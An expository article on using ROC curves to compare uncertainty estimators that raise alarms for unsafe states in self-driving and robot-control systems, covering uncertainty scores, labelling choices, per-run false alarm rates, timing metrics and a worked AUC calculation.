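# ROC curves for comparing uncertainty estimators that flag unsafe states

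## Uncertainty scores as danger alarms, and the two error rates

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph that shows how well an alarm separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. The alarm sounds when a measured number exceeds a threshold. For every possible threshold, the curve shows the share of dangerous cases that would set off the alarm and the share of harmless cases that would also do so. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also causes more false alarms. Researchers use these curves, among other things, to compare methods for detecting when a machine-learning system, such as the software that steers a car or moves a robot arm, is about to fail.

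An uncertainty estimator gives each state a score, which is higher when the model's output is less certain. The score and a threshold together form a safety indicator, which either raises an alarm or doesn't. The alarm is meant to flag unsafe states, which lead to a defined harm or failure within a stated time if nobody intervenes.

Radar engineers began developing the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve in 1941, during the Second World War, to help decide whether a signal at the receiver came from an enemy object or from noise. The name refers to that receiver. Psychologists soon adopted the method to study how people perceive signals, and medical researchers used it to evaluate diagnostic tests.

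### A steering network with an alarm

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) worked with a neural network that keeps a simulated car in its lane by computing a steering angle from only a front camera's images. They trained it on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving. In snow, fog or darkness the car sometimes leaves the track, and the steering angle itself gives no sign of this, because the network outputs an angle for a snow-covered road just as it does for a clear one.

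They added a second output, an uncertainty score for each image. They needed no examples of crashes to turn this score into an alarm. They recorded scores on ordinary sunny laps, kept the highest score in each short stretch of driving, and fitted a probability distribution to those peaks. They then set the threshold at a level that ordinary driving should exceed only rarely, for instance once in 100 or 1,000 stretches.

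The test of the alarm used drives containing 265 failures, some caused by bad weather and some by faults deliberately planted in the networks' training. A failure counted as caught if the score crossed the threshold in a window up to three seconds before the car left the track. The best versions caught about 94% to 96% of failures on average. The network was small and the simulator simple, and the result is now mainly of historical interest, but people still use the method of setting a threshold from ordinary driving and raising an alarm when the score crosses it.

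### How one image yields several predictions

Most uncertainty scores measure spread, so they need more than one prediction for the same input. There are two standard ways to get them.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, which keeps the units from relying too heavily on one another. Engineers normally disable it once training ends, but in dropout sampling (or Monte Carlo dropout) they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random selection of units, so the outputs differ a little. Grewal and colleagues got their best dropout results by switching off 5% of units and making 32 passes.

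A deep ensemble is a more direct method, in which engineers train several copies of the network from different random starting weights and run all of them on the image.

Ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates than dropout. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain that dropout passes are all variations on one trained solution, so they tend to resemble each other and understate the uncertainty, especially on inputs far from the training data. Separately trained networks reach different solutions. However, five networks need five times the training and memory of one, and the gains diminish beyond about five. Dropout can still be slower when the car is driving. In the steering study, an ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 13.6 for 32 dropout passes.

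### Four scores

**Predictive variance** suits a network that outputs a number. If $T$ predictions $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$ have mean $\bar y$, then

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-\bar y)^2 .$$

Suppose three networks predict steering angles of 4, 5 and 6 degrees. The mean is 5 and the variance is 0.67. If they instead predict −10, 5 and 20 degrees, the mean is still 5, so the car would steer the same way, but the variance is 150.

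The other scores are computed from probabilities over a list of options. A steering controller can also give such probabilities if its range of angles is divided into intervals. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) uses 200 narrow intervals. Here, $p_m(c)$ is the probability that prediction $m$ gives to option $c$, and $\bar p(c)$ is the average over all $M$ predictions.

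**Predictive entropy** measures how evenly the average prediction spreads over the options:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c}\bar p(c)\ln \bar p(c).$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln C$ nats for $C$ options, when all are equally likely. It can also be computed from a single prediction. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) equipped a real racing car with a classifier that sorts the track ahead into seven classes, from hard left to hard right. The controller reduced the requested speed when uncertainty was high. Mean entropy was 0.61 for straights that the classifier recognised correctly and 2.45 for hard right turns that it mistook for medium ones.

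**Mutual information** is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

It is zero when all the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

**Ensemble disagreement** covers scores that compare the members directly, two at a time. A common one averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, over all pairs:

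$$D = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{c}p_i(c)\ln\frac{p_i(c)}{p_j(c)}.$$

This pairwise divergence is never smaller than the mutual information. It can become very large when one member gives almost no probability to an option that another member favours, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe bounded variants that avoid the problem. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) go well beyond small classifiers. They start from the pairwise divergence to derive a disagreement score for large robot-control models that generate whole sequences of movements.

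### Doubt that data can remove, and doubt that it can't

Entropy and mutual information can differ greatly for the same average prediction. For example, a car at a fork might use two networks to choose between "left" and "right".

| The two predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
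| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

In the first row, the two networks make opposite predictions with fairly high confidence. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.325, which leaves a mutual information of 0.368. Both networks learned from the same data, so the data evidently did not settle what to do at this fork, and more examples of such forks should bring their predictions closer. Uncertainty that more data can remove is usually called epistemic uncertainty.

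In the second row, both networks output even odds. The average and its entropy are the same as before, but the mutual information is zero. Perhaps human drivers at this fork go left half the time and right the other half, in which case more recordings would only confirm the even split. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the situation itself.

An alarm based on entropy would treat the two forks alike, while one based on mutual information would sound only at the first. Mutual information therefore avoids a false alarm at the second fork, where either branch is safe, but it can also miss dangerous ambiguity. In thick fog, for example, several well-trained networks might all agree that the road could go either way. Which score makes the better alarm depends on what tends to go wrong, and has to be determined by testing.

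The split is also less clean than the formulas suggest. In the third row, the two networks favour opposite turns, yet the mutual information is only 0.020 because each prediction is close to even. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as a known weakness of mutual information, which can miss real disagreement between models with uncertain predictions. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with small ensembles. With $N$ predictions, the average entropy and the mutual information can no longer vary independently once the average entropy falls below $\ln(2)/N$. For two networks that limit is 0.347 nats, so the first row of the table is already in the affected region. When the predictions are very confident, mutual information must be the smaller of the two. In the paper's tests on image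 classifiers, mutual information's share of the total entropy shrank to about 20% in the largest networks. Average entropy was often better at detecting images of unfamiliar classes, although mutual information should in theory be better at this. Larger ensembles raised mutual information's share again.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) makes the split with variances instead. For a single option, the removable part is the variance of $p_m(c)$ across the models, and the ambiguous part is the average of $p_m(c)(1-p_m(c))$. For "left", these are 0.16 and 0.09 in the first row, and 0 and 0.25 in the second. This version gives the same conclusion about the two forks and avoids some of the formal defects of mutual information.

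### Four outcomes and two error rates

Once any uncertainty score has a threshold, each case has one of four outcomes. Here, "positive" always means the unsafe class.

| | Unsafe state | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True positive (TP), a hit | False positive (FP), a false alarm |
| **No alarm** | False negative (FN), a miss | True negative (TN) |

Counting the cases in each cell gives the quantities that everything else rests on:

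- The true positive rate, $\text{TPR} = TP/(TP+FN)$, is the share of unsafe cases that raise an alarm.
- The miss rate, $1-\text{TPR}$, is the share of unsafe cases that raise none. Some papers call it the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate, $\text{FPR} = FP/(FP+TN)$, is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm.
- The base rate is the share of all cases met in use that are unsafe.

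The miss rate is the fraction of unsafe cases that the alarm fails to flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of safe cases that it flags. Adding a thousand more uneventful laps to a test therefore doesn't change the miss rate, and the FPR stays roughly the same if the new laps resemble the old ones.

Neither error rate means much alone, since an alarm that sounds constantly has a miss rate of zero. In the steering study, the 32-pass dropout alarm and the five-network ensemble caught similar shares of failures (92% and 94%), but only 37% of the dropout alarms were correct, against 78% for the ensemble. This comparison isn't quite fair, because each method ran at its own best threshold, and the ensemble's was stricter.

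Accuracy, the share of all cases that the alarm gets right, is a misleading summary of both kinds of error when dangers are rare. Suppose 100,000 moments of driving include 100 unsafe ones, a base rate of 0.1%. An alarm that never sounds is right about all 99,900 safe moments, so its accuracy is 99.9%. An alarm with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 90 of the 100 unsafe moments and sounds falsely 999 times. Its accuracy is about 99.0%, lower than that of the alarm that never sounds.

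The reason is plain from the formula. With base rate $\pi$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR}),$$

and at $\pi = 0.001$ the safe cases carry 999 times the weight of the unsafe ones. To beat silence, an alarm with a TPR of 90% would need an FPR below about 0.09%. Accuracy in effect prices a missed crash the same as a needless warning, which nobody designing a safety system would accept.

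### The assumption under test

Using an uncertainty score as a danger alarm assumes that uncertainty goes with danger. Grewal and colleagues state this as an intuition. Conditions that the training data did not cover should raise the score, and those should also be the conditions in which the car fails. The formulas guarantee neither step, because the scores measure how predictions spread and contain no information about hazards such as cliffs or pedestrians.

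There is good evidence that uncertainty and danger are often linked. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) scored the uncertainty of simulated drivers using five dropout passes, adding the mutual information of their action choices to the spread in their estimates of how well things were going. Drivers in the most uncertain tenth crashed, left the road or failed to finish 14.8 times as often as those in the least uncertain tenth. This is a strong association, but it doesn't establish how good an alarm the score would make, because the ratio compares only the two ends of the scale. An alarm that flagged only the most uncertain tenth would miss every failure in the other nine tenths.

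Römer and colleagues warn that, for modern general-purpose robot models, an unfamiliar-looking scene is not by itself a reliable sign of coming failure. In *Centaur* (2025), a study of a driving planner, the best uncertainty score had a TPR of 62.8%, so it missed more than a third of the failures. A model can also be confident and wrong, in which case a threshold on its uncertainty won't flag the error.

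An alarm can also do harm in the other direction. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests a monitor that combines the entropy of a planner's candidate trajectories with the gap between the top two. The threshold, about 0.923, came from 40 routes not used in the test, and three high readings in a row triggered a request to slow down. On 160 other routes, the car's success rate fell from 63.8% without the monitor to 46.3% with it. Some of that drop may come from the response rather than the score, since a car that brakes correctly but then stands still until time runs out also fails the route. A ROC curve evaluates the score separately from the response, because it depends only on how the scores of unsafe states compare with those of safe ones.

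## Defining an unsafe case: labels, time windows and whole runs

A ROC curve compares the scores of unsafe cases with those of safe ones, so someone must first label each case safe or unsafe. This means deciding what counts as harm, how far ahead to look for it, and whether a case is a single camera frame or an entire drive. These decisions can change the curve a great deal even when every score stays the same.

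### Crashes, judgements and safety margins

The most direct label is the outcome, such as the car leaving the track or the robot running out of time with the blocks still on the table. Outcomes are hard to dispute, but labeling by outcome alone counts a near miss as safe. A person watching the recordings can also mark near misses, but two people won't always agree, and someone who has seen the crash will probably find the seconds before it more alarming than they looked at the time.

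Defining an unsafe case by a physical margin avoids some of these problems. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) calls a situation unsafe when a safety score, such as the time to collision, falls below a chosen limit. The paper's driver-warning system uses the distance to other road users, adjusted so that a car straight ahead counts as closer than one equally far to the side.

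The limit still has to be chosen, and the choice changes the ROC curve. Suppose a test contains eight moments of driving, and for each one we know the uncertainty score at that moment and the smallest gap to another car over the next three seconds.

| Smallest gap (metres) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

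If "unsafe" means a gap under 1.5 metres, two moments are unsafe. If it means a gap under 4 metres, four are.

| Alarm threshold | Limit of 1.5 m | Limit of 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | TPR 100%, FPR 0% | TPR 50%, FPR 0% |
| 0.55 | TPR 100%, FPR 17% | TPR 75%, FPR 0% |
| 0.35 | TPR 100%, FPR 50% | TPR 100%, FPR 25% |

The tight limit gives a perfect curve, since a threshold of 0.70 catches both unsafe moments without a false alarm. Under the wide limit, no threshold catches every unsafe moment without a false alarm. The alarm at the 3-metre gap is false under the tight limit but a hit under the wide one, so the wide limit has the lower FPR in the last two rows. Widening the limit helps an estimator that reacts to near misses and hurts one that reacts only to crashes. This can reverse the ranking of two estimators, so it makes sense to draw the curve for several limits.

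Luo and colleagues varied the limit on nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, while aiming for a miss rate of at most 5%. The miss rate stayed below 5% and the FPR very low. But their method resets the threshold for each limit, using examples that are unsafe under that limit, so an engineer who changes the limit and keeps the old threshold can't expect the same results.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and unsafe

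Many uncertainty scores react to unfamiliar inputs. A test that mixes ordinary scenes with strange ones and counts the strange ones as positives measures how well a score detects unfamiliar scenes rather than unsafe ones.

Some robot experiments make the difference easy to measure. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) built FIPER, a failure alarm for robots that learn from human demonstrations, and tested it on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into place, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table. A run is positive if the robot doesn't complete the task within the time limit. In the three simulated tasks, the researchers also made some runs unfamiliar, for example by changing the size of the blocks.

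If an alarm flagged every unfamiliar run and no others, the robots' success rates would be enough to work out how well it predicted failure.

| Task | Familiar runs that failed | Unfamiliar runs that failed | TPR of a perfect novelty alarm | FPR of a perfect novelty alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 11% of 100 | 43% of 300 | 92% | 66% |
| Stacking | 40% of 200 | 64% of 600 | 83% | 64% |
| Pushing a T | 60% of 150 | 71% of 150 | 54% | 42% |

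A perfect novelty detector would therefore raise a false alarm in about two thirds of the successful sorting runs, because the robot often succeeds with the new blocks. Its TPR would be 92%, but flagging runs at random at the same rate would catch 75% of the failures, since three quarters of the sorting runs were unfamiliar by design. On the T-pushing task, a perfect novelty detector would be barely better than guessing.

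"The model was wrong" is another possible label, but a wrong prediction is not always unsafe. A steering angle that is two degrees off does no harm on a wide, straight road. A robot often has no single right action, since it can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and a movement that differs from the human demonstration may work just as well. Failures can also have causes other than a bad prediction. In the pretzel task, the researchers sometimes twisted the rope about its own axis, and after the robot had laid it down, the rope crept back towards its old shape.

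A failed task isn't necessarily harmful either. Römer and colleagues point out that a misplaced object in a warehouse is often not dangerous, whereas a late warning in robotic surgery could be. Robotics papers mostly count failed tasks, so a high TPR shows that the alarm predicts failures, but not how many of those failures would hurt anyone.

### What would have happened without the intervention

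A state is unsafe if harm would follow without intervention, which makes the label counterfactual. Luo and colleagues define the label by what would happen if no warning were given.

Recordings of supervised systems often don't show what would have happened without intervention. Suppose an alarm sounds, the safety driver brakes, and the car stops a metre short of a lorry. If the analyst labels drives by their outcome, this drive is safe and the alarm counts as false, although it was right. More alert drivers prevent more crashes, so a good alarm is wrongly marked false more often. Labelling every intervention as unsafe has the opposite fault, because drivers also brake when nothing would have happened. The ROC curve then partly measures how well the score predicts the driver's nervousness.

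Interventions can also reduce the number of frames that show a failure. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), an operator stopped the physical robot about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in the failed attempts showed the failure.

When a failure does little harm, the simplest approach is to let it happen. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, ran their failure monitor on a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. They recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot, so every failure ran its course and they could later score rival monitors on the same recordings. This would be too dangerous with a car approaching a lorry, so studies of driving and flying usually have to simulate what would have happened without intervention.

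James Kuchar, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based a separate curve, the System Operating Characteristic, on the counterfactual. He presented it for aircraft alerting in 1996 and applied it to cars a year later. *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) explains that the curve describes the trade-off between unnecessary alerts and collisions, using probabilistic models of the sensors, the vehicle's motion and the human response.

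The calculation starts at the moment when the alert would sound and follows two sets of possible futures. In one set the alert stays silent and the vehicle carries on. In the other the alert sounds, and the driver or pilot reacts after some delay and tries to avoid the hazard. The two quantities are then

$$P(\text{unnecessary alert}) = 1 - P(\text{collision}\mid\text{no alert}),$$

$$P(\text{successful alert}) = 1 - P(\text{collision}\mid\text{alert}).$$

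Suppose a car is closing on a stationary queue. At 60 metres, 30% of the simulated futures without an alert end in a collision, compared with 5% of those with one. An alert at 60 metres therefore has a 70% probability of being unnecessary and a 95% probability of succeeding. At 25 metres the collision probabilities might be 80% and 40%, so an alert there is less likely to be unnecessary (20%) but also less likely to succeed (60%). Plotting these two probabilities for every possible alert distance gives the curve. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare include a diagram from Kuchar with successful alerts on the vertical axis and false alarms on the horizontal axis, so the ideal system is in the top left corner, as on a ROC curve.

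Kuchar's plot resembles a ROC curve, but its axes measure different things. The horizontal axis of a ROC curve is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm, whereas Kuchar's is the chance that a given alert wasn't needed. His vertical axis also takes the response into account. An alert half a second before impact may count as a hit on a ROC curve, but it counts as a failure in Kuchar's calculation because nobody can brake in half a second. His "success" also includes unnecessary alerts, since those end without a collision too. It is more useful to compare the probability of a collision with and without the alert. In the example, the alert at 60 metres lowers it from 30% to 5%.

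The method depends on how good the models are. If the simulated driver brakes harder than real drivers do, every alert looks more successful than it is. Where the models are good, engineers can set thresholds directly from the collision risk. In *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, Carpenter and Kuchar designed an alert for aircraft approaching parallel runways. It sounds when the collision probability exceeds an acceptable level. Their target rate was one accident per thousand blunders that trigger an alert, which matched the estimate for an existing runway monitoring system.

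### Frames, windows and runs

Most estimators produce a score for every camera frame or control step, so the easiest curve to draw treats each step as a case. But when a robot stops for a false alarm, it interrupts the whole task, however many steps it completed without one. Its operator therefore wants to know the share of safe runs with at least one false alarm.

The two rates can be very far apart. If each step of a safe run has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, and the steps are independent, a run of $n$ steps has

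$$\text{FPR}_{\text{run}} = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$, so an alarm with an FPR that looks excellent per step would go off in nearly two thirds of safe runs. To bring the rate per run down to 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

Luo and colleagues note that real steps aren't independent, because measurements from nearby moments are correlated. False alarms therefore come in bursts. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, the rate per run would be 1% if all the steps in a run always crossed the threshold together, and 100% if every safe run contained exactly one false alarm. Since the same rate per step is compatible with almost any rate per run, the rate per run has to be measured on whole runs.

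With a fixed threshold, a run raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so one number per run is enough to draw the curve. FIPER offers a threshold of this kind, based on the highest score in each of 50 successful runs. For a target FPR of 10%, the threshold is the 46th lowest of these 50 scores. If new safe runs resemble the recorded ones, at most 10% of them should raise an alarm.

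They also tried setting a separate threshold for each time step, based on the spread of scores at that step alone. They averaged the results over target rates from 1% to 10%. FIPER uses two scores. When either could trigger the alarm, the step-by-step thresholds caused false alarms in 95% of successful runs, and the thresholds based on the peaks caused them in 57%. When both scores had to agree, the figures were 35% and 13%. All four exceed the targets, partly because the test included unfamiliar scenes and the 50 runs did not. The gap between the two types of threshold is about what one would expect when every step adds another chance of a false alarm.

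A window is longer than a step and shorter than a run. The analyst cuts a drive into stretches of a few seconds and counts a stretch as flagged if any frame in it crosses the threshold. This suits long drives, where counting a whole three-hour run as flagged because of one false alarm would be too coarse. FIPER instead uses a window to add up the scores of the most recent steps, so that a single odd frame doesn't set off the alarm. In its tests, alarms that judged each step by itself flagged most of the successful runs.

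Differences in run length can distort scores for whole runs. A robot that succeeds stops early, while one that fails often continues until time runs out. Failed runs therefore have more steps in which the score could peak, so even random noise will tend to reach a higher maximum in them. Römer and colleagues found a similar problem with alarms that add up all the scores since the start of a run. These alarms detected failures late, and mainly because failed runs last longer. Comparing runs over the same number of steps removes this advantage. It also helps to include a baseline alarm that uses only elapsed time, which any worthwhile estimator should beat.

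For a system that operates continuously, false alarms per hour is a more meaningful figure than either rate:

$$\text{false alarms per hour} = \frac{\text{number of separate false alarms}}{\text{hours of safe operation}} .$$

At ten frames a second, an FPR of 1% per frame gives 360 false alarm frames an hour. If they come in bursts of 20, the driver hears 18 alarms an hour. An FPR per run can also be converted to false alarms per hour if each run counts at most one alarm. An FPR of 10% per run means 12 false alarms an hour for a robot whose tasks take 30 seconds, but 1.2 an hour for a car on five-minute trips. Two papers can therefore report the same FPR even though one system raises false alarms ten times as often as the other.

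### Alarms that come too late or too early

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act, so the label usually includes a detection window. If harm occurs at time $t_h$, an alarm counts as a hit only between $t_h - b$ and $t_h - a$, where $a$ is the time needed to respond and $b$ is the longest lead time at which an alarm could plausibly refer to that event. At 50 km/h on a dry road, a driver needs about one second to react and the car roughly two more to stop, so $a$ should be around three seconds if the aim is to stop before the hazard.

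Frames recorded after the failure must be excluded. Once a car is in a ditch, its camera shows grass at an odd angle, and almost any uncertainty estimator will give that a high score. Counting those frames as unsafe cases would give the estimator credit for detecting a crash that has already happened. Frames before the window are harder to label. A car that crashes at the end of a drive was probably fine ten minutes earlier, but it may already have been in trouble four seconds before the crash. If that moment is labeled safe, a good early warning counts as a false alarm. Many analysts therefore leave a gap before the window and exclude the frames in that gap from both classes.

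If there is no limit on timing, late alarms can make an estimator look very good. Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate from recordings when each failure began. These onset times are approximate, but the differences in alarm timing are large. When the robot-control model OpenVLA performed a set of simulated household tasks, FIPER distinguished failed runs from successful ones more accurately than the other monitors did. However, its alarms came, on average, 49% of a run's length after the failure had begun, and most of its correct detections were of little use as warnings.

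Very early alarms can come from a monitor that flags nearly every run, whether or not the run fails. With another control model, $\pi_0$, a monitor called Diff-DAgger caught 59.4 of 60 failures on average, and its alarms came well before the failures began. But its reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 93% of the successful runs.

The pretzel task gives a clearer example of luck. One baseline that Römer and colleagues tested caught all ten failures, raising its alarms on average 1% of the way through the run. Two of those failures came from a twist in the rope that shows only after the robot has put one end down, so alarms at the very start can hardly have been warnings about it. The same method also flagged 70% of the successful runs.

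Researchers disagree about whether an alarm before the onset is a good sign. Liu and colleagues treat it as a strength of the monitor. Ahmed and colleagues treat a low share of such alarms, 7% to 21% in one set of tests, as evidence that their monitor responds to the failure itself rather than to incidental differences between runs. Either interpretation can be right, depending on whether there were detectable signs of trouble before the onset. Measuring the FPR over the same early part of safe runs helps to decide between them.

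Waiting can also make sense when the evidence is weak. In *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, Winder and Kuchar designed alerting systems that consider future opportunities when deciding whether to sound an alert now. A doubtful alarm can wait for better evidence if the system will have another good chance to warn in two seconds, but not if this is the last moment at which braking would help.

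### Rewarding early alarms

Robotics researchers have begun to combine accuracy and timing in one number. Römer and colleagues proposed timestep-wise accuracy, and Liu and colleagues use almost the same measure under the name balanced time-weighted accuracy:

$$\text{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{caught}}\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T_i}\right) + \frac{N_{\text{TN}}}{N_{\text{safe}}}\right).$$

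Here $N_{\text{fail}}$ and $N_{\text{safe}}$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs, $N_{\text{TN}}$ is the number of successful runs without an alarm, $t_i$ is the time of the first alarm in failed run $i$, and $T_i$ is that run's length. FIPER's version divides by the maximum length instead of $T_i$. A detected failure counts as 1 if the alarm sounds at the start of the run, 0.5 if it sounds midway, and 0 if it sounds at the very end. Replacing every $1 - t_i/T_i$ with 1 gives the ordinary balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and $1-\text{FPR}$.

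An alarm that never sounds has a TWA of 0.5, as does one that sounds at the first step of every run and one that makes no mistakes but sounds only at the last moment. Values in the 0.6s are therefore only modestly better than having no alarm. An alarm that makes no mistakes and always sounds midway gets 0.75.

The measure gives credit in proportion to the time left in the run, regardless of the time needed to respond, so the credit does not drop sharply when a warning becomes too late to use. It penalises lucky guesses only through the false alarms that come with them. In the pretzel task, the method that flagged nearly everything at the start reached a TWA of 0.64, close to FIPER's 0.68. The measure also gives equal weight to successful and failed runs, which implies a trade-off between false alarms and missed failures that few safety engineers would choose.

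TWA is also a single number, so it doesn't show how results change with the threshold. In 1999, Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost proposed a curve that does. They were working on problems such as detecting mobile phone fraud, where earlier alarms are also more useful and a second alarm about the same fraud adds nothing. Their activity monitoring operating characteristic has one point per threshold, like a ROC curve, but plots a timeliness score against false alarms per unit of time. The user defines the score to suit the application. A car maker, for example, could give full credit to alarms more than three seconds before a crash and none to later ones. TWA is easier to put in a table, which may be why the recent robot papers prefer it.

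### FIPER and ReAP

FIPER needs no examples of failure. One of its scores measures how unfamiliar the camera images are to the robot's control model. The other is the entropy of many possible movements that the control model generates for the same image. FIPER sums each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Across the five tasks, its average TPR was 92% and its average FPR 35%, and its correct alarms came on average 30% of the way through the run. This gives a balanced accuracy of 0.78 and a TWA of 0.65, compared with 0.69 and 0.60 for the best of the four earlier methods.

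These figures slightly overstate how well all the methods perform, because the researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its TWA on the test tasks themselves. The two physical tasks had only 20 test runs each. Römer and colleagues say that an accuracy of 78% may be too low for some uses, such as an assembly line where false alarms are expensive.

ReAP learns from failures. Its detector estimates risk from the current camera image. Its predictor estimates what the scene will look like after the robot's next planned movements and how risky that would be. ReAP raises an alarm if either part does. Its output is a learned risk score rather than a measure of uncertainty, but ROC curves work the same way for both.

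The training labels come only from how each run ended. Every step of a successful run gets 0, while in a failed run the label rises evenly from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. This only roughly approximates when things went wrong, but it led to much earlier alarms than a constant label. The detector raised its alarms 45% of the way through the run on average, compared with 95% when Liu and colleagues labelled every step of a failed run 1. (These averages count a missed failure as 100%, whereas FIPER's 30% leaves misses out.) For a rival monitor, SAFE-MLP, the constant label improved balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.80 and lowered TWA from 0.62 to 0.50, so the better label depends on what the monitor is for.

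Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with FIPER and other monitors on four robot-control models in simulation.

| Control model | TWA: ReAP / FIPER | Balanced accuracy: ReAP / FIPER | Mean time of first alarm: ReAP / FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 33% / 81% |
| $\pi_0$ | 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.865 / 0.866 | 40% / 52% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 31% / 49% |
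| Fast-WAM | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.78 / 0.60 | 59% / 59% |

ReAP has a higher TWA than FIPER in every row, and it also beat all the other monitors on that measure. On plain accuracy, FIPER is level or slightly ahead in three of the four rows. Most of ReAP's advantage in TWA comes from sounding the alarm earlier, so a reader who cares only whether the alarm eventually sounds would rank the two differently. The comparison is also uneven because only ReAP was trained on failed runs. OpenVLA normally produces one movement per image, so the researchers had to generate artificial alternatives to compute FIPER's entropy. On the physical robot, ReAP had the highest TWA in two of the three tasks, but SAFE-MLP did better at folding cloth.

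All these results average over several thresholds, so they don't show the choice an operator would face. For OpenVLA, Liu and colleagues also give the counts at one setting, from 75 failed and 75 successful runs. When an alarm from either part of ReAP was enough to flag a run, the monitor caught 62 failures and flagged 21 successes (TPR 83%, FPR 28%). When both parts had to raise an alarm, it flagged only 6 successes but caught only 41 failures (TPR 55%, FPR 8%).

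## Building the curve from scores

Each of ReAP's two settings gives one operating point, plotted with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. A ROC curve joins the points for all possible thresholds. To draw one, an analyst needs only a list of cases, each with a score and a label of safe or unsafe.

1. Sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest. Call the number of unsafe cases $P$ and the number of safe cases $N$.
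2. Start at the bottom left corner, (0, 0). The threshold is above every score, so no case raises an alarm.
3. Lower the threshold past the next score. If that case is unsafe, move up by $1/P$. If it is safe, move right by $1/N$.
4. If several cases have the same score, the threshold passes them all at once. Draw one straight line that covers all their steps up and to the right.
5. Stop at the top right corner, (1, 1), where every case raises an alarm.

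### Ten states by hand

Suppose a test has four unsafe states, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.55 and 0.3, and six safe ones, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1. The curve moves up by 1/4 for each unsafe state and right by 1/6 for each safe one.

| Score just passed | State | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | unsafe | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0.8 | unsafe | 0 | 2/4 |
| 0.7 | safe | 1/6 | 2/4 |
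| 0.55 | unsafe | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.5 | safe | 2/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.4 | safe | 3/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.35 | safe | 4/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.3 | unsafe | 4/6 | 1 |
| 0.2 | safe | 5/6 | 1 |
| 0.1 | safe | 1 | 1 |

The alarm catches three of the four unsafe states with one false alarm. The fourth has a score of only 0.3, so an alarm that catches it must also flag four of the six safe states, which is an FPR of 67%. With any estimator, a single unsafe state that gets a low uncertainty score can make the FPR this high when the alarm has to catch every unsafe state.

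The area under the curve (AUC) is easy to add up, because each step to the right adds a column 1/6 wide, as tall as the TPR at that moment:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac{2}{4}+\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{3}{4}+1+1\right)=\tfrac{19}{24}\approx 0.79 .$$

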